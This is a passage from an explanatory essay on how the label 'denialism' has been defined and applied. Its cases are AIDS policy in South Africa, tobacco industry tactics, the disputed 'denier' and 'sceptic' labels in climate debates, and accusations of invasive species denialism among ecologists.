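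The total depends heavily on the share of patients South Africa could have reached by 2005. If it could have reached only 40%, the total falls to 226,800, and if it could have reached 70%, it rises to 503,300. Neighbouring Namibia reached 71% and Botswana 85%, so the assumption of 50% looks cautious. Lack of money does not explain the whole gap, because the government restricted nevirapine that it could have had for free and obstructed a $72 million grant from the Global Fund, an international body that finances treatment. Nicoli Nattrass had earlier used the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy, as her comparison. She estimated 343,000 preventable deaths, according to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, but her figure covers 1999 to 2007, so the two estimates are less similar than they appear.

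Chigwedere and colleagues attributed the deaths to decisions by the country's leaders. AIDSTruth, a group that campaigned against the dissenters, attributed them to "AIDS denialism", which implies that doubts about HIV led to those decisions. Mbeki's own statements make that likely, but the calculated number of deaths does not depend on his reasons.

### The definition and its list of features

Most scholars who write about denialism start from a definition by two American brothers, the physiologist Mark Hoofnagle and the lawyer Chris Hoofnagle. In *What is Denialism?* (2007), they defined it as the use of rhetorical tactics to give the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none. They wrote that people resort to these tactics when they have few or no facts to set against a scientific consensus or overwhelming evidence. Diethelm and McKee brought the idea into a public health journal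 with *Denialism* (2009). They argued that denialists combine some or all of five features "in a concerted way", and drew most of their examples from the tobacco industry.

Denialists need to explain why nearly all the experts disagree with them, so they allege a conspiracy. In a variant called inversionism, they accuse their opponents of doing what they themselves do. A 1983 Philip Morris report, for instance, described smoking research as the product of an "anti-smoking industry" that manufactured evidence.

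Denialists also rely on fake experts. In 1974 an executive at the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds devised a system for scoring scientists by how far they supported the industry. Philip Morris later recruited scientists, whom it called "Whitecoats", to counter the evidence on second-hand smoke, largely through front organisations that hid its involvement.

Selectivity means citing the few papers that suit one's case, or attacking the weakest papers on the other side as if the rest depended on them. Opponents of vaccination kept citing a 1998 study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, even after 10 of its 13 authors retracted that suggestion.

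The fourth feature is demanding more than research can deliver. In the early 1990s Philip Morris promoted a standard that treated an odds ratio of 2 or less as too weak to show a cause. An odds ratio of 2 means exposure doubles the odds of disease. The standard would have dismissed most findings about second-hand smoke, however many studies agreed.

Misrepresentation and faulty logic come last. One example is the argument that second-hand smoke must cause either all the diseases on a list or none of them, so that doubt about whether it causes breast cancer becomes a reason to doubt the rest.

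The two authors added a sixth feature a year later, the manufacture of doubt, according to *What Is Denialism?* (2024), a Leipzig University review of 50 publications. This means treating any scientific disagreement, real or imagined, as proof that a whole subject is controversial. A petition by AIDS dissenters fits this description. It declared that "many biochemical scientists" now questioned the role of HIV, although many signatories had no training in virology, epidemiology or even basic biology.

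### Can an outsider check for a consensus?

All six features describe how people argue and don't show who is right. A campaigner can cite only favourable studies in defence of a true conclusion, and a scientist can reject a well-established finding politely, without alleging a conspiracy. The definition therefore depends on its requirement that a consensus exist before anyone can be called a denialist.

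An outsider can check this condition for HIV without repeating the research. Chigwedere and colleagues cite randomised trials of AIDS drugs, and the regulators around the world and international health bodies that approved or endorsed the treatment. These institutions work in different countries and have different interests, so they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake or joined the same plot.

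Tobacco is a harder case because it involves several separate findings. The official view in Britain since 1962, and in the United States since 1964, has been that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency endorsed the separate claim that long exposure to second-hand smoke also causes it. Two further claims are that half an hour's exposure can give a healthy person a heart attack, and that smoking bans reduce heart attacks at once. A consensus on the first claim does not extend to the last, yet a critic could call somebody who doubted any of them a tobacco denialist.

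Dismissing someone as a fake expert also risks being circular. Diethelm and McKee describe fake experts as people whose views are "entirely inconsistent with established knowledge". If this alone disqualifies an expert, nobody who disagrees can count against the consensus, which becomes unanimous by definition. The Hoofnagles' test is partly independent of the person's conclusions, because it also depends on whether they have real experience in the field or merely impressive credentials. Duesberg would do rather badly on it, despite his eminence, because he had not worked on HIV.

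West, in *The Denialism Frame*, a guest post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, makes a broader objection. He argues that conspiracy theories, bad logic and selective citation turn up on both sides of any long public quarrel, and that readers must already know a subject well to recognize selective citation. By then they have probably formed a view about who is right and don't need a list of features. West also doubts that a consensus is a safe guide, because social pressure can produce agreement among scientists. His argument about the features is convincing. His doubt about consensus is weaker where many independent bodies have tested a claim, and he accepts that the evidence on HIV is conclusive. It has more force early in a dispute, when an outsider cannot easily tell a settled question from one on which most experts lean the same way.

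### Can an outsider check for bad faith?

Hoofnagle and Hoofnagle wrote that denialists "are not honest brokers" and have no interest in the truth, though they exempted people merely taken in by denialist arguments. Diethelm and McKee were more cautious, listing as motives greed, ideology or faith, and eccentricity, which media attention may encourage. Jacob Sullum, in Reason's *If You Question the Deadliness of Secondhand Smoke*, complained that the list leaves out a sincere difference of opinion about the evidence. Diethelm and McKee did not accuse every denialist of lying, since people who act from ideology or faith may well be sincere, but they did attribute every denialist's view to something other than the evidence.

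Documents describing how the tobacco companies scored and recruited scientists are direct proof of the companies' bad faith. Diethelm and McKee also said that the industry knew from its secret animal experiments that stale second-hand smoke was more toxic, volume for volume, than smoke inhaled directly. Outsiders could check such claims only after these documents became public. The documents show what the companies planned, which may differ from what each scientist they paid believed.

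By contrast, it is hard to explain how some AIDS dissenters behaved unless they believed what they said. Kalichman cites AIDSTruth's accounts of more than 25 prominent denialists who died of AIDS. Christine Maggiore, who had HIV and led a dissenting group, took no antiretroviral drugs during pregnancy and breastfed her children. Her daughter died of HIV-related pneumonia in 2005, and Maggiore still did not accept that the virus was responsible. Money may have mattered to others in the movement, who sold vitamins or consultations, so no single judgement about motive fits all the dissenters.

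McKee and Diethelm (2010) emphasised how people respond to evidence in their BMJ article, *How the growth of denialism undermines public health*. They described people who hold untrue views with "an unshakeable faith" and never admit a mistake, however much evidence contradicts them. They wrote that some such views are harmless but others lead to deaths, and their first example was the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS. Outsiders can sometimes check how people respond to evidence, as when the AIDS dissenters got the survival figures they had asked for and did not change their minds. But this check identifies stubbornness, and a stubborn person can still be honest. *Denialism as Applied Skepticism*, a philosophical paper, rejects any sharp line between denialism and scepticism. It argues that denialists may well resemble one another, as some psychologists have found, without being different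 in kind from sceptics.

The distinction matters because calling people denialists can justify refusing to debate them. Diethelm and McKee did not want to silence denialists, but they advised scientists to stop debating the subject with them and expose their tactics instead. The Hoofnagles were blunter, writing "We don't argue with cranks." Refusing to debate saves scientists from repeatedly answering refuted claims if the label is accurate, but ends an argument they needed to have if it is wrong. Even when the label is accurate, refusal may backfire, since Smith and Novella, who think it right to exclude HIV denial from public forums, admit that exclusion feeds the dissenters' complaints of oppression.

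### Michael Siegel and the "30-minute" claim

Michael Siegel, a public health researcher at Boston University, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, Siegel (2007) accepted that years of exposure to secondhand smoke cause heart disease. But he objected to a claim by Action on Smoking and Health, an American campaigning group, that 30 minutes of exposure could raise a non-smoker's risk of a fatal heart attack to that of a smoker. The group had attributed this claim to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a US government agency.

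The CDC had in fact written that half an hour's exposure to secondhand smoke changes how the artery lining works about as much as active smoking does. It relied on an experiment that found this change but no reduction in resting blood flow to the heart. Siegel pointed out that a single fatty meal also affects the artery lining, but that nobody should conclude one meal can give a healthy person a heart attack.

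By Siegel's own account, people in the movement responded by calling him a traitor and a fanatic and accusing him of taking tobacco money. The manager of an email list on tobacco policy removed him, saying that his posts had lowered the quality of the discussion. Siegel wrote that nobody had tried to refute his scientific argument. This is Siegel's side of the story, and not everyone outside the movement trusted him. The blog post *"Heresy" versus "true belief" in the epidemiology of secondhand smoke* (2007) describes its writer as "of two minds" about him.

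*Warning*, a commentary published with Siegel's article, reports that the journal asked for papers on political threats to epidemiologists and expected them to be about industry and government, but every submission was about anti-tobacco activists. The submissions were few and voluntary, so they cannot show how common such attacks were. The journal also chose a paper by James Enstrom, whose 2003 study found no link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer or heart disease. Diethelm and McKee use that study as an example of flawed work that denialists like to cite.

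When anti-smoking advocates published an article on denialism, Siegel objected that it put scientists who doubt that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in the same class as Holocaust deniers. He thought these scientists were wrong but considered it reasonable to question a relative risk of about 1.3, meaning that the disease is 1.3 times as common among people exposed to smoke. Siegel (2009), in *Anti-Smoking Advocates Reaffirm their Contention*, quotes the advocates' reply that they supported open debate about genuine controversies, but not when one side used "highly selective evidence" to suggest a controversy that did not exist. They added that the 1.3 came from weak studies and that measuring exposure directly gave 1.57. However, the 1.57 was for heart disease and stroke, while Siegel's 1.3 was for lung cancer, and the confidence interval for the 1.57, from 1.08 to 2.28, includes 1.3.

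Their reply also mentioned rapid falls in heart attacks after smoking bans, and Siegel accused them of selectivity in turn. In the Italian study they cited, the rate among people aged 65 to 74 fell by 6.0% in both the year before the ban and the year after it. He wrote that they would be denialists by their own criteria, but he declined to call them that and said they were simply wrong. His own figures are open to the same complaint. For people aged 35 to 64, he compared a fall of 6.3% after the ban with one of 8.5% between 2002 and 2003. He also gave an average for the two years before the ban, but did not mention that the fall in the second year was only about 1.5%. Experts who argue about real data can easily find selectivity in each other's work, which is a reason to treat selectivity alone as a poor sign of denialism.

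### A narrower definition

Public health scholars have kept the word, and some have tried to restrict it. The Leipzig review found no agreed definition in the publications it examined, which seldom distinguished denialism from denial. It proposed limiting "denialism" to systematic, motivated efforts to create the impression of a legitimate debate where a well-founded consensus exists. Parents who refuse a vaccine because they have never seen the evidence would not be denialists under this definition. Camargo (2026), in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, adopts this definition and emphasises intention, arguing that a mistake is not denialism and that a conflict of interest does not automatically discredit research. He concedes that intentions are hard to establish, but argues that a detailed enough account of what people did can reveal them, as the tobacco companies' internal documents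 did.

Under this version, Siegel would not be a denialist, because he disputed claims on which no consensus existed and gave reasons anybody could check. Its effect on the AIDS case is less clear. Camargo includes Mbeki among his examples and suggests that an anti-colonial agenda may have influenced him more than money did. But if Mbeki truly distrusted Western medicine, he may have thought the debate was real. The Leipzig review includes emotional and ideological motives as well as financial ones, and if ideology is enough, many sincere believers are still denialists. The review also collects 11 tactics from the literature, up from the original five. One is questioning scientists' personal motives, and anyone who calls a scientist such as Duesberg a denialist in this sense has to do the same.

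## "Denier", "sceptic" and "alarmist" in the climate dispute, 1990s to 2020s

People can accept or reject each of four claims about climate change: that the Earth is warming, that human emissions are the main cause, that the effects will be severe, and that governments should act quickly. Scientists agree about the first two far more than anyone agrees about the last. But campaigners have called people "deniers" for rejecting any of the four, and most of those people would rather be called sceptics.

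### How the words changed hands

From the early 1980s, "sceptic" was mainly a label that people who accepted global warming used for their critics. In June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA physicist, told a US Senate committee that global warming was under way, and people who disagreed called him an "alarmist". Chemnick (2015), in *There’s no denying this label packs a political punch*, reports that newspapers that year called his opponents "contrarians" or "skeptics". "Skeptic" was the dominant term by 1997, when governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to limit emissions, and the critics then began using it for themselves. Marc Morano, who publishes the website Climate Depot, thought it apt because his side doubted the claim that a consensus had ended the debate.

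Scientists then wanted to reclaim the word "sceptic". Keith Seitter, as executive director of the American Meteorological Society, wrote that every trained scientist should be a sceptic, in the sense of demanding solid evidence before accepting a claim. He had seen self-described climate sceptics accept convenient claims on almost no evidence and climate scientists dismiss reasonable alternatives as silly, and he thought neither group was being sceptical. "Sceptic" is also a loaded label, but a flattering one, because it implies that the person weighs evidence carefully.

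"Denier" came later. Chemnick traces its use in the climate dispute to a 1997 article in The Guardian, and "climate denier" to a 2003 article by the British campaigners George Marshall and Mark Lynas, who wanted the words to sting. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich counted 10 uses of "denier" in the English-language press in 2000 and 3,183 in 2014. It overtook "skeptic" in 2013.

Many people called "deniers" heard a comparison with Holocaust denial. Myron Ebell, who led a coalition of conservative and libertarian groups, said the word was "meant to be offensive", according to Scientific American's *Climate Deniers, You're Climate Deniers*. Some people who used the word were also uneasy with it. Joe Romm, a climate communicator who is Jewish, once lamented the association and proposed "delayer" or "disinformer" instead, as Yale Climate Connections' *The List Goes On ... and On ... and On* reports.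 By 2015 he was defending "denier". He said the comparison would taint someone only if Holocaust deniers were much worse than climate science deniers, which he did not believe.

The critics answered with "alarmist" and "warmist". Edmund Burke used "alarmist" in 1793 to praise people who warned against the French revolutionaries, but in the climate dispute, calling someone an alarmist presupposes that the danger is exaggerated. Amelia Sharman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, observed in Cambridge Network's *Lose the labels in climate change debate* that calling somebody an alarmist makes their warning seem less important than saying they are sounding an alarm. Chemnick credits Morano with coining "warmist", but Yale Climate Connections found it in a 1989 New York Times language column, where it simply meant someone who accepted the theory.

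A few critics were happy to be called deniers. Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the BBC in 2010 that he preferred "denier" to "sceptic", because "sceptic" implied a "strong presumptive case" to be sceptical about and he thought no such case existed. Steve Milloy, who runs the website JunkScience.com, also said he was glad to be a denier, according to *Why Is It Called Denial?*, a page by the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of climate science and evolution. Lindzen used the noun as neutrally as the verb "deny", keeping the word but rejecting its presupposition. Marshall had said that a side wins when its opponents start using its language, but Lindzen and Milloy used the word without conceding anything.

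News organisations chose different labels. In December 2014 the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, a group that opposes pseudoscience, asked journalists to stop calling deniers "sceptics". Its letter, quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Label obsession degrades coverage of climate change* (2015), defined denial as rejecting ideas in advance "without objective consideration", which a reporter can seldom observe. In 2015 the Associated Press dropped both "sceptic" and "denier" and recommended "climate change doubters" or "those who reject mainstream climate science". Morano welcomed the decision because "doubter" suggested there was still room for debate, and Salon's *Wrong, wrong, wrong* (2015) took his approval as proof that the agency was wrong. In 2019 The Guardian replaced "climate sceptic" with "climate science denier", as TheWrap's *Guardian Issues New Style Guide* reported.

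Individual journalists had no common rule either. In Discover's *Who's a Skeptic/Denier/Dissenter/Contrarian?*, Charles Petit explained that he wrote "skeptic" for people who sounded reasonable and "denier" for those who were angry and insulting, so his label depended on their manner. John Fleck, a reporter in Albuquerque, used neither word. He argued that words which mean different things to different readers will mislead some of them, and that a descriptive phrase is safer.

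### "Greenhouse sceptics" in the Australian press

Jaspal, Nerlich and van Vuuren (2015), in *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press*, searched a newspaper database for the label "greenhouse sceptic". They found it in 158 Australian articles between 1989 and 2013, with peaks in 1990, 1997 and 2006, and analysed the themes of 50 articles from those three years.

In 1990 journalists applied the label "sceptic" to other people, often admiringly. One article called Lindzen an "iconoclast". Journalists also wrote about John Daly, a self-taught Australian critic of greenhouse science. The organisers of a scientific congress refused to let him present a paper, and a senior scientist explained, "He's not a scientist." A sympathetic columnist asked why well-funded scientists would want to gag a lone sceptic. The AIDS dissenters had likewise treated their exclusion as evidence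 of oppression.

Jaspal and colleagues conclude that by 1997 sceptics were proudly using the label for themselves. Their evidence is rather thin. One example is an article that called the American politician Malcolm Wallop a "self-confessed greenhouse sceptic", but reporters normally use "self-confessed" for faults.

In the articles from 2006, one federal minister described himself as a greenhouse sceptic, while a state politician, Ted Baillieu, rejected the name. The geologist Chris Sharples wanted to call the critics "contrarians", arguing that real sceptics demand evidence and these people ignored it. After a newspaper columnist wrote of "vocal deniers", Christopher Pearson complained in The Australian that the phrase had made sceptics "the moral equivalent of anti-Semites". Nerlich (2015) believes that this backlash helped strengthen the sceptics' identity.

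That would support the idea that labels harden disagreement. But articles from three peak years can show only how writers used a word. Australia also had a severe drought and a long political fight over emissions in this period, and either could have pushed the two sides further apart.

### The 2010 study that sorted scientists

The dispute over labels reached a leading scientific journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), when Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) published *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*. They divided 1,372 researchers into those convinced by the evidence that human emissions had caused much of the recent warming and those unconvinced by it. Researchers counted as unconvinced if they had signed public statements or petitions expressing doubt, and as convinced if they had signed public statements of support or contributed to the 2007 report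 of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

The study compared the two groups' publications and citations. About 97% of the leading researchers were convinced, and the unconvinced had much less expertise on these measures. Only three people were in both groups, two of them because they had signed something they did not support.

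One researcher complained that the study had misclassified him because of a statement he had signed in 1992. Other critics called it a blacklist. Anderegg and colleagues replied that they had published no names, only links to petitions that were already public. They admitted they had assumed the IPCC contributors were convinced, but said the results were similar when they left out contributors who had not also signed a statement. Whatever its flaws, this kind of counting lets an outsider check whether a consensus exists, while calling someone a "denier" assumes that it does.

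The paper used the mild words "convinced" and "unconvinced" for its groups, but it also listed "climate denier" among its key terms. In a letter to the journal, *Climate denier, skeptic, or contrarian?*, O'Neill and Boykoff (2010) objected that such terms depend on the subject and context, and that using them indiscriminately would "further polarize views on climate change". Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, answered that denialism was "well established in the literature" and cited Diethelm and McKee's article. But they agreed with their critics about the effect of labels, and declined to call their whole unconvinced group "contrarians" because "blanket labeling could further polarize the discourse".

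Seitter adopted "convinced" and "unconvinced" because neither implies a value judgement. Finding a neutral word is easier than keeping such judgements out of a study. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, a later comparison of scientists and their critics, used "contrarian" as a term that was "not negatively charged". However, one of the three sources for its list of contrarians was a website's "global warming denier database".

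### What people on both sides told interviewers

In 2015, Candice Howarth, of Anglia Ruskin University, and Sharman reviewed the academic literature on climate labels, along with some online writing. They concluded that all the labels, including "sceptic", contribute to polarisation. In The Conversation's *Deniers vs alarmists*, they argue that contemptuous names let stereotypes go unexamined and allow people to ignore an opponent whose opinion might have changed. The names also describe only the extremes, leaving none for the many people who take no part in the debate. And because one word covers many different reasons for holding a view, it discourages people from asking about them. These mechanisms are plausible, but the review did not measure them.

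In *Climate stories*, Sharman and Howarth (2015) also interviewed 11 British climate scientists and 11 "sceptical voices", whom they found through newspapers, blogs and the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group critical of climate policy. One scientist said that labels make people angry and defensive and "deepen the polarisation and the entrenchment of views". A sceptic said that labelling is the best way to shut down a debate. Another thought that people who say "denier" don't notice that members of the public with some doubts take the word to mean them too.

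Both groups said this, which is striking, but people who have been insulted are not neutral witnesses to the effects of insults. The scientists had also been called "a moron" and "a liar, a cheat, a fraud", so words like "alarmist" can't account for all their anger.

The interviews also suggest that the hostility has sources other than the labels. Several scientists thought their opponents did not understand the science or felt threatened by it. Sceptics accused scientists of protecting their jobs, and one hoped to report them to the police for fraud. Changing the labels would not change these beliefs. Yet many people in both groups accepted that complete certainty about the climate is impossible, and both groups said that much of the dispute was really about policy.

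### The case for "denial" and its three kinds

NCSE admits that every choice of words has problems. It uses "denial" for unwarranted doubt as well as outright rejection, and says that it means the word descriptively. It chose the word for brevity and to match how scholars and journalists use it. It also cites the historian Spencer Weart, who argued that doubt about global warming was reasonable until the 1980s. After that, in his account, the critics moved from scientific papers to political and personal attacks in the popular media, and "at some point" stopped being sceptics and became deniers.

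Weart's argument meets the consensus condition, since it makes the label depend on when a person doubted and what scientists knew by then. But it is hard to date the consensus on each claim. One reader of the Yale article accepted that emissions cause warming but expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to produce about 1.8°C, rather than the usual estimate of 3°C, and complained of being called a denier for it. The reader's figure was within the likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in the IPCC's 2013 report, but below the narrower range of 2.5 to 4°C in its 2021 report.

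Mendy, Karlsson and Lindvall (2024), in *Counteracting climate denial*, a systematic review of 65 articles, acknowledges that some scholars consider the word polarising. They keep it because they regard the rejection of climate science as a form of pseudoscience, and think that "scepticism" lends it the good name of a scientific habit. They distinguish three kinds of denial, which come from research on how people deny atrocities:

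- Literal denial is the claim that global warming is not happening.
- Interpretive denial accepts that the climate is changing but denies that this is a crisis.
- Implicatory denial accepts the facts but denies what follows from them psychologically, politically or morally.

The sociologist Kari Norgaard studied implicatory denial in a Norwegian village whose economy was suffering from climate change. The villagers knew about global warming but went about daily life as though it did not exist.

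The consensus condition holds less well further down this list. An outsider can check that scientists agree about the warming, but whether its effects amount to a crisis is partly a matter of values, and measurements can't establish what people should do about it. Kert Davies of Greenpeace told Chemnick that denial includes "denying that we need to move quickly", and approved of using "denier" for opponents of President Obama's plan to cut emissions from power stations. The Conversation's *There are three types of climate change denier* claims in its headline that most of us are at least one of them. Used that broadly, the label no longer identifies people who reject evidence.

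Separating the kinds of doubt about climate change is useful, but it doesn't require the word "denial". *How climate change skeptics (try to) spread their ideas* and *Foundations of climate change denial* both sort doubts into those about the warming trend, its human cause and its impact, but the first calls all of them "skepticism" and the second calls them "denial".

### The case against, and the evidence on each side

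*Questioning the Wisdom of Denier Discourse*, a 2012 Breakthrough Institute column, argues that the audience that matters is the undecided public, who may take name-calling as a sign of ideology. It also describes how Romm placed the columnist Joe Nocera, a possible ally who accepted climate science, among the "climate ignorati" after Nocera supported an oil pipeline. The column calls the appeal to established usage circular, because campaigners and journalists seem to have popularised "denier", sympathetic scholars adopted it, and campaigners then cited the scholars. The column offers this history as an impression, and a word with partisan origins can still be accurate. But the objection counts against NCSE and the PNAS reply, which both relied on established usage.

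The label can also distort research. *Correlates of climate change skepticism* notes that people who are merely uncertain usually outnumber those who reject the science, and that using one pejorative term for both groups has obscured how many people are in the second.

Neither side has much evidence that its preferred vocabulary works. Davies said events had proved that "it actually does hurt to be called a denier". After Google and other companies left the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, it threatened in 2015 to sue two organisations for saying that it promoted climate denial. This shows that the word can damage an organisation's reputation, but not that it changes anyone's view of the climate. In any case, Google's Eric Schmidt had openly accused the group of "just literally lying".

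People who want to drop the labels can cite interviews and arguments about audiences. Of the articles Mendy and colleagues reviewed, 27 tested ways of changing people's minds, such as teaching, warning people in advance about misleading arguments, and using speakers whom conservatives trust. Several had some success, and these methods do not require calling anyone a denier. However, the review does not compare the effects of "denier" and "sceptic". Mendy and colleagues also report that people who took part in organised discussions of climate scenarios became less doubtful, but had returned to their original positions a year later.

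### "Climate doomers" and "crypto-denialism"

The labels "doomer" and "doomist" also spread in the late 2010s, as critics applied them to people who thought it was too late to prevent disaster. Jem Bendell, a British professor of sustainability, argued in *Deep Adaptation* (2018) that climate change would inevitably cause society to collapse, and soon. The novelist Jonathan Franzen wrote in The New Yorker in 2019 that people should admit they could not prevent a climate catastrophe and should prepare for one. The American climate scientist Michael Mann has described doomism as a form of "crypto-denialism", and argued in *The New Climate War* (2021) that despair leads to the same inaction as denial.

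Mann's phrase links two loaded labels. "Crypto-" suggests that doomers secretly share the deniers' position, but Bendell and Franzen accept that the world is warming, that people are causing it and that the results will be terrible. Some doomers do contradict a scientific finding when they say that cutting emissions would make no difference, because the IPCC reports that future warming depends heavily on future emissions. Franzen, however, thought emissions were worth cutting even if this could not prevent a catastrophe.

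Apart from the label, Mann's charge is a claim about consequences that researchers can test, and the results so far are mixed. Mendy and colleagues found some articles that advise against frightening people and others in which negative emotions increased concern and support for cutting emissions. They also warn that alarm without a hopeful course of action could leave people feeling helpless.

Bendell had made the same accusation against many of his fellow environmentalists. He borrowed the ideas of interpretive and implicatory denial to argue that they knew the facts but kept busy with work that could no longer prevent a collapse. Each man could call the other side denialists because a charge of implicatory denial depends on which response the facts require, and the two men disagreed about that response.

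## Experts who called other experts denialists or conspiracy theorists, 2017 to 2024

In two disputes from 2017 onward, more of the people under attack were established researchers than in the earlier disputes over HIV and climate change. Peter Duesberg had never done research on HIV, and the climate researchers who doubted the consensus had published much less than those who accepted it. From 2017, some ecologists accused critics of their field, including other ecologists, of denialism. In 2020, a group of scientists condemned "conspiracy theories" about the origin of COVID-19, and a year later other well-qualified scientists defended an idea the phrase seemed to cover.

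### The charge of "invasive species denialism"

Invasion biologists study species that people have carried to new places, such as rats on Pacific islands and zebra mussels in the North American Great Lakes. Some of these species have helped wipe out native ones. The field's critics include ecologists, philosophers and journalists, many of whom think invasion biologists are too hostile to introduced species in general.

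The conservation biologists James Russell and Tim Blackburn brought the word "denialism" into the argument over invasive species. Russell and Blackburn (2017) wrote that informed scepticism was important but denialism was counterproductive, and that denialism arose when people confused uncertainty about the species' effects with differences in values. Russell was blunter with reporters, saying that critics were rejecting established scientific fact, according to *Denial of invasive species threat worries scientists* (2016). They singled out articles in The New York Times, New Scientist and The Economist, according to IBTimes UK's *Those who believe invasive species aren't a problem*.

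Other scientists published four critical responses. In one, Crowley, Hinchliffe and colleagues pointed out that quarrels over invasive species often involve ethical, cultural and political differences as well as scientific evidence. Russell and Blackburn (2017), in *Invasive alien species*, replied that they "did not intend to be provocative". They also repeated that denial was increasing, but gave no evidence.

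Ricciardi and Ryan (2017) tried to show that denialism was growing in *The exponential growth of invasive species denialism*. They listed 77 articles, books and broadcasts that they considered denialist, by 67 authors, and fitted the curve e^(0.18*x* − 2.10) to the number that appeared each year, where *x* is the number of years since 1990. The fitted number doubles about every four years and reaches 13 in 2016.

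The way they counted makes this growth hard to interpret. They included items that presented denialist views as equivalent to scientific ones, so a newspaper article that gave both sides equal space could count. They also did not compare the 77 items with the total amount written about invasive species, which had also grown rapidly. Other researchers reanalysed the trend in 2018 and concluded that denialism, if it existed at all, was not becoming more common.

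Ricciardi and Ryan did try to meet the consensus condition. They said the vast majority of invasion biologists agreed that a species' place of origin affects how it behaves in a new place, and that introducing species poses "significant risks" to biodiversity and ecosystems. An outsider can check some of the evidence for the second point. In a 2005 study of extinct animals, for example, invasive species had played a part in more than half of the extinctions with a known cause. It is harder to check whether a risk is significant, because that depends partly on what people value. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues regard invasions as a serious threat, but their 2025 paper, *The impacts of biological invasions*, calls such assessments "inherently subjective". It describes two spinefoot fishes that have stripped Mediterranean reefs of their algae but are also the most valuable catch in Cyprus.

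### Rereading the 77 texts

In *On allegations of invasive species denialism* (2019), Munro, Steer and Linklater checked the charge of denialism against the texts that Ricciardi and Ryan had classified as denialist. They first asked Ricciardi for the passages behind each classification. He answered that he and Ryan had read and discussed each text several times but had not kept a list of the evidence. Ryan later told them that she had extensive notes, but Ricciardi refused their request for these.

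David Munro, who had not followed the dispute, then read the 75 items in English. He looked for Diethelm and McKee's five features of denialism, which Ricciardi and Ryan said they had also used. He found no text that denied a scientific fact about invasive species. Five texts contained arguments that might fit one of the features, and only one of these fitted two. Munro and his co-authors published the passages with their reasons so that others could check their decisions.

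Munro and colleagues concluded that the critics were disputing values. A standard definition describes an invasive species as one that people have moved out of its natural range and that has a negative impact. They argued that this definition contains several judgements, including which period in history fixes a species' natural range and whose idea of a negative impact counts. It also makes it true by definition that invasive species do harm. A critic can therefore accept all of invasion biologists' measurements and still reject their conclusions about which species to remove.

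The test has weaknesses too. Only one person read the texts, and the authors admitted that looking for denialism in a document is "highly subjective". Munro was new to the dispute, but his co-authors knew the work of many of the accused and had doubted the charge from the start, as the team explained in Current Conservation's *Invasive species deniers*. They also used harsh language, calling the accusations "calumnious". Still, a reader who distrusts their verdict can look up the passages they quoted, which is impossible with the original list.

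Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Ricciardi and Ryan cited Diethelm and McKee, but they also defined denialism as ignoring or denying scientific facts and repeating claims that peer-reviewed research had already refuted. Someone can repeat a refuted claim in good faith, without alleging a conspiracy or citing fake experts, so a text could meet this definition and show few of the features Munro was looking for.

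### What the accusers answered

A year before Munro and his colleagues published their test, Ricciardi and Ryan (2018) set out their evidence against one of the accused, the philosopher Mark Sagoff. Sagoff had complained that listing his articles as denialist was a personal attack, comparable to calling him a Holocaust denier. In *Invasive species denialism revisited*, Ricciardi and Ryan replied that they had never suggested any such comparison. They cited a dictionary in which "denier" applies above all to people who will not accept a claim that most of the evidence supports. That definition could not settle the disagreement, because Sagoff disputed that the evidence supported the claim.

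Their specific criticisms are more persuasive. Sagoff had written in 2000 that few if any extinctions in the continental United States could be attributed to invasions. Ricciardi and Ryan cited a 1989 study of North American freshwater fishes, in which introduced species had contributed to about 68% of the documented extinctions. Sagoff could answer that contributing to an extinction is different from causing it. Even so, this is a dispute about facts, so Munro's finding that nobody denied any facts seems a little generous.

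Ricciardi and Ryan also caught Sagoff quoting selectively. In his reply to them, he quoted a statement that no documented plant extinction was due solely to invading plants. He attributed it to the wrong paper and left out the rest of the sentence, which said that such invasions had pushed native plants closer to extinction. Munro did not assess this passage, because Sagoff wrote it after Ricciardi and Ryan had drawn up their list.

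Other parts of their reply went beyond the evidence. They suggested that Sagoff "might have hinted at his own motives" when he complained about government spending on invasive species. They also predicted that denialism would take subtler forms, such as admitting that a few invasions do great damage but playing down the risk in general. Yet Ricciardi and Ryan accepted that many invasions are harmless, at least for now. Someone who accepts both points and thinks the average risk is low has an ordinary scientific disagreement with them about the balance of the evidence.

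The critics also used loaded labels. Ricciardi and Ryan cite writers who called invasion biology a "pseudoscience" or "green xenophobia", and one who compared the distinction between native and non-native species to racial classification in Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa. "Green xenophobia" assumes that a dislike of foreigners motivates the research. Ricciardi and Ryan objected that nobody had shown invasion biologists to be more xenophobic than other scholars. Their objection is as reasonable as the similar complaint Sagoff made about them.

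### The exchange up to 2023 and a partial change of tone

The accusations continued after Munro and colleagues asked for them to stop. In *Invasion costs, impacts, and human agency* (2020), Cuthbert, Bacher and 17 colleagues, including Russell, Blackburn and Ricciardi, answered another article by Sagoff. They urged journal editors "to reconsider acceptance of denialist essays". The biologist Radu Guiaşu and the philosopher Christopher Tindale quoted this line and considered it a call for censorship. The merit of the request, like that of refusing to debate people called denialists, depends on whether the label is accurate.

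Guiaşu and Tindale had joined the dispute in 2018 with *Logical fallacies and invasion biology*. A group that included the ecologist Daniel Simberloff replied that they had misrepresented the field and selected their evidence. In *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, Guiaşu and Tindale (2023) welcomed the moderate tone of parts of that reply, but complained that its lead author had elsewhere accused them of science denialism. They also argued that some invasion biologists make impossible demands for proof, which is one of the features Diethelm and McKee use to identify denialism. These biologists want to treat every introduced species as guilty until proven innocent, but also say that a harmless species may become harmful decades later, so no species could ever pass the test.

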